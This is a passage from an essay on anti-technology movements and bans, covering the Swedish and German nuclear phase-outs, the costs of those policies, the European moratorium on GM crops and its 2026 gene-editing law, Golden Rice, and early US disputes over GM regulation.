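Options 1 and 2 would both double the number of reactors in use from six to twelve before phasing them out, and neither gave a closing date. Parliament later chose 2010, assuming that the newest reactors would last about twenty-five years. All twelve were running by 1985. The Social Democrats could therefore tell opponents of nuclear power that it was ending and tell trade unions that no reactor would close for a long time.

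The Swedish result suited almost everyone. About 97 per cent of voters had chosen some kind of phase-out, and 58 per cent had chosen to finish the reactors. Many people probably wanted both, and a straight vote on closure would have forced them to choose. The parties that had built the reactors seem to have co-opted the movement's language, since they adopted the word "phase-out" while continuing to build. They made one real concession, a limit of twelve reactors, which Sweden has never exceeded.

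Living near a reactor did not reliably turn people against nuclear power. Option 3 did worst in Malmöhus county, the site of the Barsebäck plant, where it won under 25 per cent, and best on the island of Gotland, which had no reactor. Barsebäck's two reactors were still the only ones the government forced to close, in 1999 and 2005, partly because Denmark had long objected to a nuclear plant within sight of Copenhagen. By then parliament had dropped the 2010 deadline. Owners closed four more old reactors between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money.

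### Germany from Wyhl to Chernobyl

In 1975, wine-growers and farmers in the far south-west of Germany began an occupation of the nuclear plant building site at Wyhl because they feared that vapour from the cooling towers would damage their vines. Students from nearby Freiburg joined them, and the occupation later inspired the Clamshell Alliance. A court stopped construction in 1977, but a higher court overruled it in 1982. The state government then shelved the plant anyway because politicians no longer thought it was worth the trouble. This fits Kitschelt's (1986) observation in *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* that no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

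Citizens' groups from such campaigns helped found the Greens in 1980. The party entered the federal parliament in 1983 and held seats there when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986.

Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, used the Chernobyl disaster to test whether people protest because conditions have become worse. They counted protests reported in one national newspaper in each of four countries. Anti-nuclear protest rose sharply in Germany, slightly in France and Switzerland, and not at all in the Netherlands. Differences in fallout explain this poorly, because contamination varied greatly within countries and some parts of France recorded radiation up to four hundred times the normal level. In Kehl, on the German side of the Rhine, children were not allowed to play on the grass and people did not eat the local lettuce, while very similar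 lettuce around Strasbourg, just across the river, was declared harmless.

The German movement was already campaigning against a plant for reprocessing used fuel at Wackersdorf, in Bavaria. A demonstration there drew 80,000 people less than a month before the Chernobyl accident. The Social Democrats had opposed the plant since 1984, and in the autumn of 1986 their party congress called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. In France all the major parties continued to support nuclear power. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that political opportunities mattered far more than objective conditions. Their evidence covers only four countries, so it cannot show whether the existing campaign or the division among the parties mattered more, but it suggests that the accident alone is unlikely to explain what happened in Germany.

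### What the Greens traded in 2002

The Greens first entered the federal government in 1998, as the junior partner of Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats, after campaigning for an immediate exit from nuclear power. Schröder wanted an agreement with the power companies, partly because forcing plants to close might have led to large compensation claims. Jürgen Trittin, the Green environment minister, had to defend the compromise that the government and the companies reached in June 2000.

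Each reactor received an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on a working life of thirty-two years. A reactor that started commercial operation in 1980 would use up its allowance in about 2012, or later if it ran below the assumed output. Companies could transfer allowances from older plants to newer ones. The law, which took effect in April 2002, banned new nuclear plants and ended shipments of used fuel for reprocessing from mid-2005. In return, the government promised not to disturb the operation of existing plants as long as they met the safety rules.

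The Greens had given up a quick exit and much of their freedom to pressure the industry through regulation. In return they got a legal end to nuclear power without the state having to compensate the companies, and they stayed in office. Many activists thought this was a bad bargain and described it as a guarantee for the companies, since most reactors could run for about as long as their owners had expected. The dispute became bitter in 2001, when the government had to take back German nuclear waste from France. Trittin told party members that they had no reason to block the trains to the storage site at Gorleben. Thousands demonstrated against the transport anyway, and some chained themselves to the track.

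The Greens were co-opted to some degree, because they had grown out of the protests and were now asking people not to protest. But they also had real power, as in Selznick's informal co-optation, and they used it to pass a law phasing out nuclear power.

The activists were right that the slow timetable was a weakness. Only two operating reactors had closed under the law by 2010, when Chancellor Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the lives of the remaining seventeen, by eight years for the older ones and fourteen for the newer ones. Huge demonstrations followed. A faster exit would have been harder to undo, but the companies would have fought it harder in court, and Schröder might never have agreed to it.

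Merkel's extension lasted only a few months. After an earthquake and tsunami caused three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011, she ordered the oldest reactors shut down. Two weeks later the Greens won enough votes in Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, to lead a state government for the first time. In June the federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close eight reactors permanently and the other nine in stages by the end of 2022.

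The Fukushima accident led Merkel to change course in spring 2011, but France and Britain kept their reactors after it. Germany already had a phase-out law, most of its voters wanted an exit, and the only recent obstacle was Merkel's own extension of reactor lifetimes. The anti-nuclear movement deserves more credit for those conditions than for her decision.

The 2011 law used fixed dates, so a later government could not let a plant keep running just because it had some allowance left. It also cost taxpayers more than the negotiated version. Germany's constitutional court upheld the exit but ruled that the companies were owed some compensation, and in 2021 the government agreed to pay about €2.4 billion. The gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the closure of the last three reactors by three and a half months, to 15 April 2023.

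### Kitschelt's comparison of four countries

In a 1986 article, the political scientist Herbert Kitschelt compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on two dimensions to explain why similar movements behaved so differently and achieved such different results.

One dimension is how open a political system is to new demands. A system is more open if it has more parties, a legislature independent of the government, and ministers whom new groups can easily reach. The other is the state's capacity to carry out its policies. A central government has more capacity if it does not share power with regions, has strong control over the energy industry, and faces courts that seldom interfere.

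The openness of a political system mostly shapes critics' strategy. They lobby, petition, contest elections and take part in hearings in open systems, but are more likely to occupy sites and confront the police in closed ones. State capacity has more effect on what happens to the policy. A strong state can carry out a change of course, but it can also push ahead against opposition. In a weak state, opponents can obstruct a policy but not replace it.

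| | Strong capacity | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Open system** | Sweden: critics work through parties and win some change in policy | United States: critics work through hearings and courts, and policy stalls |
| **Closed system** | France: critics confront the state and win little | West Germany: critics confront the state, and policy stalls |

Kitschelt also added an outcome that Gamson's two tests leave out, a change in the political system itself. He expected pressure for such change in closed systems, where existing parties ignore a large group of voters. The German Greens are the obvious example. If he was right, the refusal of West Germany's main parties to listen in the 1970s helped create the Greens, who negotiated the nuclear exit a generation later.

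A rival explanation was that France protected its nuclear programme because it had no strong oil companies and needed the energy. Kitschelt replied that West Germany and Sweden also had fairly weak energy industries, yet both retreated from nuclear power. Resources' *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* offers him some support. Both France and Germany depended on imported energy, for 75 and 58 per cent of their supply respectively, but the nuclear debate developed very differently in each.

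The main objection is that each box of the table contains only one country, so any other difference between the four might explain the results just as well. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb therefore examined eighteen industrial countries in the period before Chernobyl. He found that institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among political leaders and whether the movement's goal was viable. Which mattered most depended on what the movement wanted. A later comparison, *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, concludes that neither hostile public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy.

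Some details also fit Kitschelt's scheme poorly. He treated lawsuits as a strategy for open systems, but Boyle's *Political Frames and Legal Activity* (1998) found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France as well as in West Germany and the United States. Sweden is an odd example of a responsive state, since its number of reactors doubled in the five years after the referendum. Because the structures Kitschelt described change slowly, they cannot explain why Germany extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 and shortened them in 2011. His scheme explains why Germans occupied building sites in the 1970s better than it explains when their government decided to give up nuclear power.

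### What the German exit cost

The best-known estimate of the cost comes from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019), a study of the closures that followed Fukushima. The three economists used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model to estimate how much electricity each plant would have produced if the closed reactors had still been running. They then calculated the additional pollution from the plants that replaced the reactors, and the number of deaths it would cause.

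Coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The economists put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 per cent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. They estimated 1,100 extra deaths a year, which implies a value of roughly $8 million per death. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, concluded that the closures had killed thousands of people. In the journal version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution.

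Germany burned less coal at the end of the 2010s than at the beginning, because wind and solar power grew by more than nuclear power shrank. Defenders of the phase-out often cite this in reply to the economists, but the economists compared Germany with what it would have been if it had kept its reactors, and coal use could then have fallen faster. A better reply is that this comparison assumes Germany would have built the same amount of wind and solar power either way. The government that negotiated the exit also introduced generous payments for renewable electricity, and both policies had many of the same supporters. If keeping the reactors would have weakened support for renewables, the economists' estimate is too high, though it is hard to say by how much.

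There is also the risk of a severe accident, which is difficult to price because such accidents are rare. Jarvis and colleagues answer that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate this risk for the benefits of the exit to exceed its costs, and they suggest that psychological biases played a part. This is a strong answer to people who wanted to close the reactors to save lives. It is weaker against those who objected to leaving waste for later generations, or to the kind of state they thought nuclear power required, because they might accept every number in the study and still want the reactors closed.

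The deaths still count heavily against the movement's record on safety. Germany closed its reactors before its coal plants, and on these estimates that order greatly increased the number of deaths. A campaign for safer reactors would not have led to these deaths, though it might have failed in other ways.

### How long the bans have lasted

Sweden's promise to phase out nuclear power lasted thirty years, until parliament allowed replacement reactors in 2010. But it was hard to find anyone willing to pay for a reactor, and sixteen years later no company had started building one. In June 2026 the government decided to take a 60 per cent stake in a company that plans three small reactors near the Ringhals plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Swedish state taking majority stake in Videberg Kraft* (2026), the state may contribute up to 34.3 billion kronor in capital, as well as loans and price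 guarantees, and the first reactor should start in the mid-2030s.

Sweden's nuclear politics have changed more completely than its power supply. *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus* (Cunnane, 2026) reports that four parties agreed at the end of November 2026 to form a government that would continue the nuclear expansion. Two of them, the Centre Party and the Christian Democrats, had campaigned for Option 3 in 1980.

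Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003, while Green parties were in government, and repealed it in May 2025. One reactor closed that September and another in December, leaving two in operation. The state now wants to buy all seven reactors, including the five that have closed, to run existing ones for longer and develop new ones. According to World Nuclear News' *Belgian nuclear power plant negotiations extended* (2026), the state and the owner still disagreed about the price in November 2026 and extended their talks to 12 December.

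Swiss voters approved a ban on new plants in 2017, and parliament voted to lift it in June 2026. Opponents then submitted more than 131,800 signatures to force another referendum, which could be held as early as 28 February 2027, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Like some defenders of California's law, they object mainly to the cost. One member of parliament said the country could spend each franc only once, and she would rather spend it on renewables.

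Other countries once looked to Germany's phase-out as an example. In 2024 a representative of Spain's clean energy companies defended her country's plan to close its reactors by telling a reporter to "look at Germany", according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). In November 2026 conservative parties that favour nuclear power won Spain's general election, though energy was not the main issue. The Brussels Times' *Belgium chairs European Nuclear Alliance* (2026) lists fifteen of the European Union's twenty-seven members as belonging by then to an alliance that promotes nuclear power. They include Italy, whose voters rejected nuclear power in 1987 and 2011.

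Austria's ban has lasted forty-eight years, longer than any of the others, partly because it is in constitutional law and partly because Austria never had a working reactor whose owner and employees would campaign to keep it open. Germany is now in a similar position because companies have been dismantling their closed plants. In November 2026 experts were calling for a return to nuclear power, according to Euronews' *Kernenergie* (2026). Parliament could repeal the ban quickly, but Germany would still have no reactor ready to switch on.

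## Genetically modified crops in Europe: the moratorium and what followed

For almost six years the European Union approved no genetically modified crops, because a few governments blocked the votes and supermarkets no longer wanted the ingredients. No European law ever banned the crops, whereas Austria and Germany ended nuclear power by act of parliament. Europe still grows almost no genetically modified crops, although many of its farm animals eat them.

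### What the crops do and how Europe approves them

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant whose DNA scientists have altered with the methods biologists debated at Asilomar, usually by adding a gene from another species. Monsanto's Roundup Ready soybean carries a bacterial gene that lets it survive glyphosate, the weedkiller Monsanto sold as Roundup, so a farmer can spray the whole field and kill only the weeds. Bt maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. Both crops can save farmers work or money, but shoppers would not notice a difference.

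Under the Union's first law on the subject, from 1990, a company applied to one member state, and that state's approval covered the whole Union if no other government objected. If one did, the European Commission, the Union's executive, put the application to a vote of the member governments, in which larger countries had more votes. By 1999 the fifteen governments had 87 votes and approval took 62, so any group with 26 could block approval. But if ministers failed to decide, the law required the Commission to approve the crop itself, as it did in January 1997 with a Bt maize that most governments had opposed.

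Since 2004 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has assessed applications to sell GM crops as food or feed. The company submits data on the inserted DNA, possible toxins and allergies, and effects on the environment. EFSA gives an opinion, the Commission drafts a decision and the EU's member governments vote on it. They hardly ever reach the required majority for or against, so the Commission usually decides alone.

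### Soy, supermarkets and a blocked vote

The Union approved imports of Roundup Ready soy in April 1996, and the first American harvest arrived that autumn. GM beans made up only about 2 per cent of the crop, but traders had mixed them with the rest, and well over half of processed foods contained some soy ingredient. Shoppers could not avoid the new beans by reading labels. Greenpeace activists met the ships at European ports.

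The timing was bad for Monsanto. In March 1996 the British government had admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of official assurances that beef was safe. Regulators were now giving similar assurances about soy, although BSE had nothing to do with genetic modification. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France, from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain.

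BSE cannot fully explain the hostility to GM crops, because that hostility did not match the number of BSE cases in each country. Britain had by far the most cases, but its government never joined those that blocked approvals. Austria had found no cases by April 1997, when more than 1.2 million of its citizens, about a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition for a ban on GM food and crops.

Critics wanted different things. Greenpeace opposed any release of genetically modified (GM) organisms into the environment, which amounts to abolition for crops. Friends of the Earth and its British allies asked for a five-year freeze. Consumer groups mostly wanted labels. The Confédération Paysanne, a French union of small farmers, objected to dependence on seed companies, and its members destroyed GM seed and plants. But these groups could all object to unlabelled soy that nobody could avoid. Monsanto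 and the American traders refused to keep GM beans separate from conventional ones, so food companies had no GM-free soy to offer worried customers.

In *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), the sociologists Rachel Schurman and William Munro explain why this pressure worked on some firms and not others. Monsanto sold seed to farmers, who liked it, and shoppers had no direct way to punish the company. Supermarkets were much more exposed. A handful of chains sold most of Britain's groceries, competed fiercely and put their own names on many of their products. GM ingredients earned them almost nothing, so dropping them was cheaper than defending them.

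Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, was the first to drop genetically modified ingredients, in March 1998. After alarming newspaper stories about "Frankenstein food" in early 1999, the other large British chains followed within months, as did the British arms of Unilever and Nestlé. Monsanto had spent about $5 million on European advertising in 1998, but advertising could not solve a problem faced by its customers' customers.

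In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg announced that they would block new approvals until the European Union had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. Together they had 30 votes, four more than a blocking minority required. The Commission could still have approved crops without their support, but it left the applications pending.

The five governments had declared a conditional ban, and the Union as a whole had a de facto one. The governments could meet their condition themselves, unlike California with its condition about nuclear waste, and they did so by passing laws in 2001 and 2003. The halt ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a Bt sweet maize.

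The movement deserves much of the credit, but not all of it. France had sponsored the Bt maize approved in 1997, but by June 1999 its environment minister was Dominique Voynet, a Green who owed her post to an election. Campaigners' influence is easiest to see in the condition itself, because consumer groups and retailers had demanded labels and separate supply from the start. The campaigners also won without a disaster, as nobody had shown that a GM food had hurt anyone. Some advocates of a pause on advanced AI cite the case for that reason.

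### Labels, national bans and imported feed

Under the 2003 rules, a food must carry a label if more than 0.9 per cent of any ingredient comes from a GM crop, even when the ingredient is an oil so refined that no DNA remains. Companies must also record whom they buy GM products from and sell them to, and keep those records for five years. Few food companies have been willing to sell labelled products, so the labelling rule, which was meant to give shoppers a choice, has worked almost as a ban.

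The trade dispute over the moratorium mattered less than either side expected. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the moratorium had caused "undue delay" and that six countries had banned approved crops without a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether GM food was safe or whether the EU could require approval before sale.

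By then the halt had ended, so there was little to undo. The complainants never imposed trade sanctions, and Canada and Argentina later settled. The national bans stayed in place. In 2009 the Commission asked governments to make Austria and Hungary lift theirs, and a large majority of them refused.

A 2015 law gave such bans a firmer legal basis. It lets a country cite reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects to forbid the cultivation of a crop that the Union has approved. A government can't contradict EFSA's findings on safety, so a national ban, like California's reactor law, has to rest on other grounds. Within months, seventeen countries and four regions, including Scotland and Wales, had opted out. Some campaigners still distrusted the law, because a government that could ban a crop at home had less reason to vote against approving it across the Union.

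Farmers in the European Union now grow only one GM crop, a Bt maize, nearly all of it in Spain. In 2018 it covered roughly 100,000 hectares, while American farmers planted more than 70 million hectares of GM crops.

The campaigners did not stop GM imports. Europe buys about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soybean meal a year, most of it GM, to feed chickens, pigs and cattle, and the Commission keeps approving new varieties for this use. Meat, milk and eggs from these animals need no GM label. Schurman and Munro's argument helps explain the campaigners' failure, since shoppers who cannot tell what an animal ate are unlikely to punish the supermarket for it. Several British chains had promised that their poultry ate no GM feed, but they dropped the promise in 2013, when non-GM soy became harder to find, and suffered little for it.

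There is little sign that the critics were co-opted. Greenpeace takes no money from companies or governments, and the supermarkets were allies only while it suited them. But while the critics kept most GM crops out of European fields, the strict rules meant that they also helped protect the biggest seed companies from small competitors, which few critics of Monsanto can have wanted. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, put the cost of getting a GM crop through European approval at several tens of millions of euros, which in practice only large multinationals can afford.

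### Scientific academies and the safety question

The campaigners lost standing with scientists as evidence accumulated. In 2010 the European Commission summarised 25 years of research it had funded, involving more than 500 independent groups, and concluded that GM plants were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed more than 900 publications for a 2016 report and found no substantiated evidence that GM crops on the market were less safe to eat than other crops. These findings concern crops already sold, so they do not guarantee that every future crop will be safe, but they are very strong evidence against the claim that GM food is inherently dangerous.

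Critics had stronger evidence on the environment. The British government compared GM and ordinary crops in about sixty fields each and published the results in 2003. Fields of GM beet and spring rape had fewer weeds and weed seeds, and fewer of some insects, than ordinary fields, while fields of GM maize had more. These differences came from the weedkillers farmers used with each crop, not from the added gene. The American academies also found that heavy reliance on glyphosate had produced resistant weeds, a serious problem for farmers. These results support rules on how farmers use particular crops, but not a ban on the whole technology.

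### Golden Rice and the laureates' letter

The most serious charge against the campaigners concerns Golden Rice, a crop that never had much to do with European farms. It contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. According to World Health Organization figures in The Argument's *When environmentalists choose panic over progress*, up to 500,000 children a year go blind because they lack the vitamin, and about half of them die within twelve months. Many of the children at risk live mainly on rice.

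In June 2016 more than a hundred Nobel laureates published a letter urging Greenpeace to give up its campaign against GM crops in general and Golden Rice in particular. They asked how many poor people had to die before the world considered this a "crime against humanity". More than a third of all living laureates eventually signed.

Greenpeace replied that nobody was blocking Golden Rice. It argued that after more than twenty years of research, the rice was still not on sale and nobody had shown that it would cure vitamin A deficiency. It also said companies were using the rice to win acceptance for more profitable GM crops. Greenpeace preferred to spend money on more varied diets and on farming methods that did not need GM seed.

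Greenpeace was largely right about the state of golden rice in 2016, but activists did not cause the technical problems that had slowed its development. Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer, who led the project, announced the first version in 2000, but it contained too little beta-carotene to help much. The company Syngenta produced a far richer version in 2005. Breeders then had to cross the new genes into varieties that Asian farmers would plant, and they had to switch lines when the one they first concentrated on gave disappointing yields in field trials.

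The claim that nobody was blocking the rice was much weaker. Protesters had destroyed a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013, and Greenpeace was campaigning against approval at the time. Potrykus put most of the blame on regulation that treated every GM plant as a special hazard, which he thought had delayed the project by many years. Campaigners had fought for strict regulation, so they bear some responsibility for that delay, though it is very hard to say how much.

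The critics' role is clear after 2021, when the Philippines approved commercial planting of Golden Rice. In April 2024 the country's Court of Appeals revoked the permit at the request of a Filipino farmers' network, Greenpeace and others. The court imposed a conditional ban, stopping planting until someone adequately showed the rice to be safe, which it held the government had not done. It did not find that the rice had harmed anyone. Food regulators in Australia, Canada and the United States had already judged the rice safe to eat. Greenpeace welcomed the ruling, and one of the scientists behind the rice called it "a catastrophe".

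The Argument refers to studies estimating that millions of children could have escaped blindness or death if planting had begun in the early 2000s, but names none. In a better-known 2014 estimate, the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman calculated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life to the delay over roughly a decade. If each death meant fifty lost years, that would be about 28,000 deaths. Their calculation also assumed that the rice was ready in about 2000, which it was not.

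The number of deaths that opposition caused is therefore probably far below the millions, though nobody has a reliable figure. High-dose vitamin A capsules, which UNICEF credits with cutting child deaths from all causes by 12 to 24 per cent, also limit the extra benefit the rice could have brought. But capsules do not reach every child, and a movement that gets a useful crop removed from the fields without evidence of harm is responsible for the consequences.

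The dispute hurt Greenpeace's credibility among scientists but did much less damage to its influence on European policy. The laureates' letter did not lead to the repeal of any labelling rule or national ban. European politicians listened more closely when scientists asked them to treat a newer technique differently.

### Gene editing and the 2018 ruling

Gene editing changes a plant's DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, dates from 2012. It cuts the DNA, and the cell often makes a small error when it repairs the cut, which can switch off a gene. Regnault-Roger and colleagues report that small changes of this general kind make up 92 per cent of recorded edits in crops. The same change could also happen by chance, and a laboratory often cannot tell whether editing or chance produced it.

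The Confédération Paysanne and other groups argued that plants made with newer methods, such as gene editing, were legally GMOs. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice agreed that the 2001 GMO law covered them. This was a large victory for the critics, because it extended the costly approval process and the labels to plants that contained no foreign genes. But the ruling was hard to enforce, because a customs laboratory cannot easily identify an unapproved edited tomato if its DNA looks like that of an ordinary one. In 2021 the Commission concluded that the law was not fit for these plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a new one.

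In January 2024, shortly before the European Parliament's first votes on gene-edited plants, 37 Nobel laureates and other scientists urged its members to "reject the darkness of anti-science fearmongering" (Fortune, 2024). Parliament supported easier rules for these plants but attached two conditions that critics valued: labels on all products from the plants and a complete ban on patents for them (e-mc2.gr, *European Parliament adopts its position on gene-edited plants*). It closed its first reading that April by 336 votes to 238, with 41 abstentions (European Parliament, *New Genomic Techniques*, 2024).

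The deal negotiated with governments included neither condition. Parliament's environment committee backed it by 59 votes to 24 in January 2026, according to Euractiv's *Gene-editing rules clear first parliamentary hurdle* (2026). Socialist, Green and Left members tried to amend it in June, and Agence Europe's *MEPs to vote in plenary on amendments tabled by left-wing groups* counts 37 amendments in all. But Parliament approved the governments' text on 17 June.

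### What the 2026 law allows

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) covers plants made by editing their existing DNA or adding DNA from a plant that breeders could cross with them, and divides these plants into two categories.

Category 1 is for plants that could have arisen in nature or through ordinary breeding. An edit may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, or delete any number. A stretch of DNA that codes for a protein may have no more than three such edits. Longer insertions are allowed if the sequence already exists in plants that breeders could cross with the crop and does not break up one of the crop's own genes in a way unknown in those plants. A plant may have at most 20 edits in total for each copy of its genome, so a tomato, with two copies, could have up to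 40, and bread wheat, with six, up to 120.

A plant that exceeds these limits falls into category 2. So does any edited plant designed to tolerate a weedkiller or produce a known insecticide, however small the edit.

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Crops with genes from unrelated species |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety assessment under GMO law** | No | Yes, with adapted requirements | Yes |
| **Label on seed** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
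| **GMO label on food** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Countries may opt out of growing it** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Allowed in organic farming** | No | No | No |

Roundup Ready soy and Bt maize, the crops that started the fight, stay under the old rules. Developers cannot easily use gene editing to avoid those rules, because the law excludes crops that tolerate weedkiller or produce insecticide from category 1. To that extent the critics kept what they had won between 1998 and 2015, but they lost what they had gained from the 2018 ruling.

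### How campaigners divided over it

Friends of the Earth Europe called the vote "a dark day for European citizens" and complained, in a statement in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), that Parliament had exempted the new plants from all safety checks, tracing and labelling. That is an overstatement, since category 2 plants are still subject to all three, and seed from category 1 plants must carry a label and appear in a public database. Governments can also take emergency measures against a category 1 plant that poses a serious risk. But Friends of the Earth is right that shoppers will not be able to tell whether bread contains category 1 wheat, and the demand for a right to know had brought the movement together in 1996.

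WePlanet, an environmental group that had campaigned for the law, welcomed it. Its *Giving Genes a Chance* describes the old opposition as the "irrational fears" of conservative lobbyists and activists who dislike technology. Environmentalists had disagreed about GM crops before, but now they had organised on both sides of a European vote.

They disagree partly about the science. France's food safety agency questioned the basis of the category 1 limits, and EFSA replied that spontaneous mutation already produces plants with the same types and numbers of changes. This is a good defence of the limits as a description of nature, but it does not prove that every plant within them is harmless. Conventional breeding offers no such proof either, and ordinary new varieties do not have to pass a GMO assessment.

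The argument about corporate power is stronger. AgNavigator's *EU embraces ‘product-based’ gene editing rules* (2026) reports that Bayer, Syngenta and Corteva had long wanted rules based on a plant's characteristics instead of the technique that produced it. Cheaper approval should also help small breeders, but only if they can use the patented plants. The law requires applicants to disclose relevant patents and the Commission to study their effects, but the code of conduct on licensing is voluntary. These safeguards are weak compared with the full patent ban that Parliament had wanted.

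The law came into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, according to the European Commission, the old GMO rules cover edited plants. England already has a similar system (Defra, *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation*, 2026). Campaigners have turned to the technical rules on what a company must submit to qualify for category 1. In September, *Submission of Claire Robinson, Co-Director, GMWatch and Michael Antoniou* (2026) told the Commission that the limits on edits were not adequate by themselves. Even Friends of the Earth Europe does not expect the new plants to be ready for sale in the next few years, so campaigners have some time to press the point.

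## Genetically modified food in the United States: from bans to labels

American critics of genetic engineering never won a halt on approvals like Europe's. In the 1980s they sued to keep modified bacteria out of fields, and in the 2000s they persuaded a few counties to ban modified crops. By 2012 national groups were asking mainly for labels on genetically modified (GM) food. Congress passed a weak labeling law in 2016, when more than 90% of the country's maize and soybeans were already GM.

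### Rifkin and the frost bacteria

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that helps ice crystals form, so plants that carry these bacteria suffer frost damage just below freezing. Steven Lindow, a plant pathologist at the University of California, Berkeley, removed the gene for this protein, hoping that the resulting "ice-minus" bacteria would crowd out the ordinary ones on a crop. In April 1983 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose guidelines had at first forbidden any release of recombinant organisms, approved a test on potatoes in northern California.

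Jeremy Rifkin, the activist whose supporters had sung at the National Academy's forum in 1977, sued that September. Like the opponents of the Calvert Cliffs reactor, he relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, arguing that NIH had not properly assessed the effects of the release. The director of the Missouri Botanical Garden supported him, pointing out in an affidavit that NIH's advisory committee had no ecologist (Coyne 2023, *Genetically Altered Bacteria Are Released into the Environment*).

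In May 1984 a federal judge stopped Lindow's test and every similar one. In February 1985 an appeals court lifted the ban on the other tests but kept the block on Lindow's. Kimball (1985), in *Deliberate Release of Genetically Altered Frost Inhibiting Bacteria*, thought the judges were right, because NIH's only discussion of whether the bacteria might spread was a remark in its committee's minutes that few would survive the journey.

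The company Advanced Genetic Sciences finally sprayed similar bacteria on strawberry plants on 24 April 1987, and Lindow planted his potatoes five days later. In *Testing The Future*, Baskin (1987) blames the delay on Rifkin, but also on federal agencies that had not decided how to regulate such tests, people who lived near the proposed sites, and the company itself, which had prematurely treated trees on its own roof.

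The bacteria stayed on or near the treated plants. The potatoes suffered 80 per cent less frost damage, but Lindow concluded that natural strains worked about as well, so the delay probably did farmers little harm in this case, though it may have done more elsewhere. One research director told Baskin that more than a handful of companies had given up work on engineered microbes, and another firm killed its bacteria before spraying them to avoid the rules.

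Those rules were Rifkin's main policy win. While his suits delayed the tests, the agencies had to work out who would review a release and how. In June 1986 the White House published a framework that divided the job among them. Rifkin sued to overturn it and lost. Time's *The Most Hated Man in Science* estimates that he lost more often than he won, but credits him with forcing the government to set up procedures.

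Rifkin had a dreadful reputation among scientists. Norton Zinder, who had helped to start the 1974 moratorium, called him a "fool" and a "demagogue". The Harvard palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould wrote that he did not think he had read a shoddier work than one of Rifkin's books. Rifkin had warned that ice-minus bacteria might disrupt rainfall, and he admitted that he sometimes used scare tactics. Yet W. French Anderson, an NIH researcher whom he had attacked, said that in private the two men agreed "almost exactly". Two courts accepted Rifkin's sound complaint about NIH's paperwork, but his predictions made it easy for scientists to ignore him. Andrew Kimbrell, a lawyer at his foundation, later founded the Center for Food Safety, which brought many of the lawsuits over labels.

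### The 1992 policy

In May 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it would presume GM foods to be "generally recognized as safe", a legal category that exempts ingredients from approval as food additives. Open Casebook's *FDA 1992 GRAS Strategy* explains the policy's premise that a food's safety depends on its characteristics, not on how it was made. A tomato with a new toxin or allergen would need attention whether a breeder or a genetic engineer had produced it. Companies could consult the FDA before selling a new crop but did not have to.

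Most GM foods in the United States, such as those made from Roundup Ready soy, could go on sale without any agency's approval, so critics had no application to contest and no vote to block. By contrast, opponents of a reactor could contest its licence at a hearing, and opponents of GM crops in Europe could lobby ministers before a vote. US agencies did have some oversight of GM crops. The Agriculture Department regulated field trials, and the Environmental Protection Agency had to judge whether the insecticide in crops such as Bt maize was safe to eat.

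A coalition that included a religious congregation challenged the policy in court. FDA's *Court Updates and Other Enforcement Activities 2001* summarises the September 2000 ruling, which went against the coalition on every point. The judge held that the policy was not a major federal action, so the FDA did not have to assess its environmental effects. Rifkin's best legal tactic therefore could not work here. The judge also accepted the FDA's view that it could not require a label merely because consumers wanted one. The suit had uncovered internal FDA memos, including one in which an official reported that the agency's experts thought genetic engineering and ordinary breeding "lead to different risks". As in the Union of Concerned Scientists' appeal over the Pilgrim reactor, the court still deferred to the agency.

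### Mendocino and the county bans

Unable to influence federal agencies, some critics tried local government. In March 2004 Mendocino, a wine-growing county north of San Francisco, became the first US county to ban raising GM crops and animals. About 57 per cent of voters supported the measure, although CropLife America, a trade association of pesticide and biotechnology companies, spent more than $600,000 opposing it. Organic farmers were among its strongest supporters because they feared that GM pollen would reach their fields and drive away customers.

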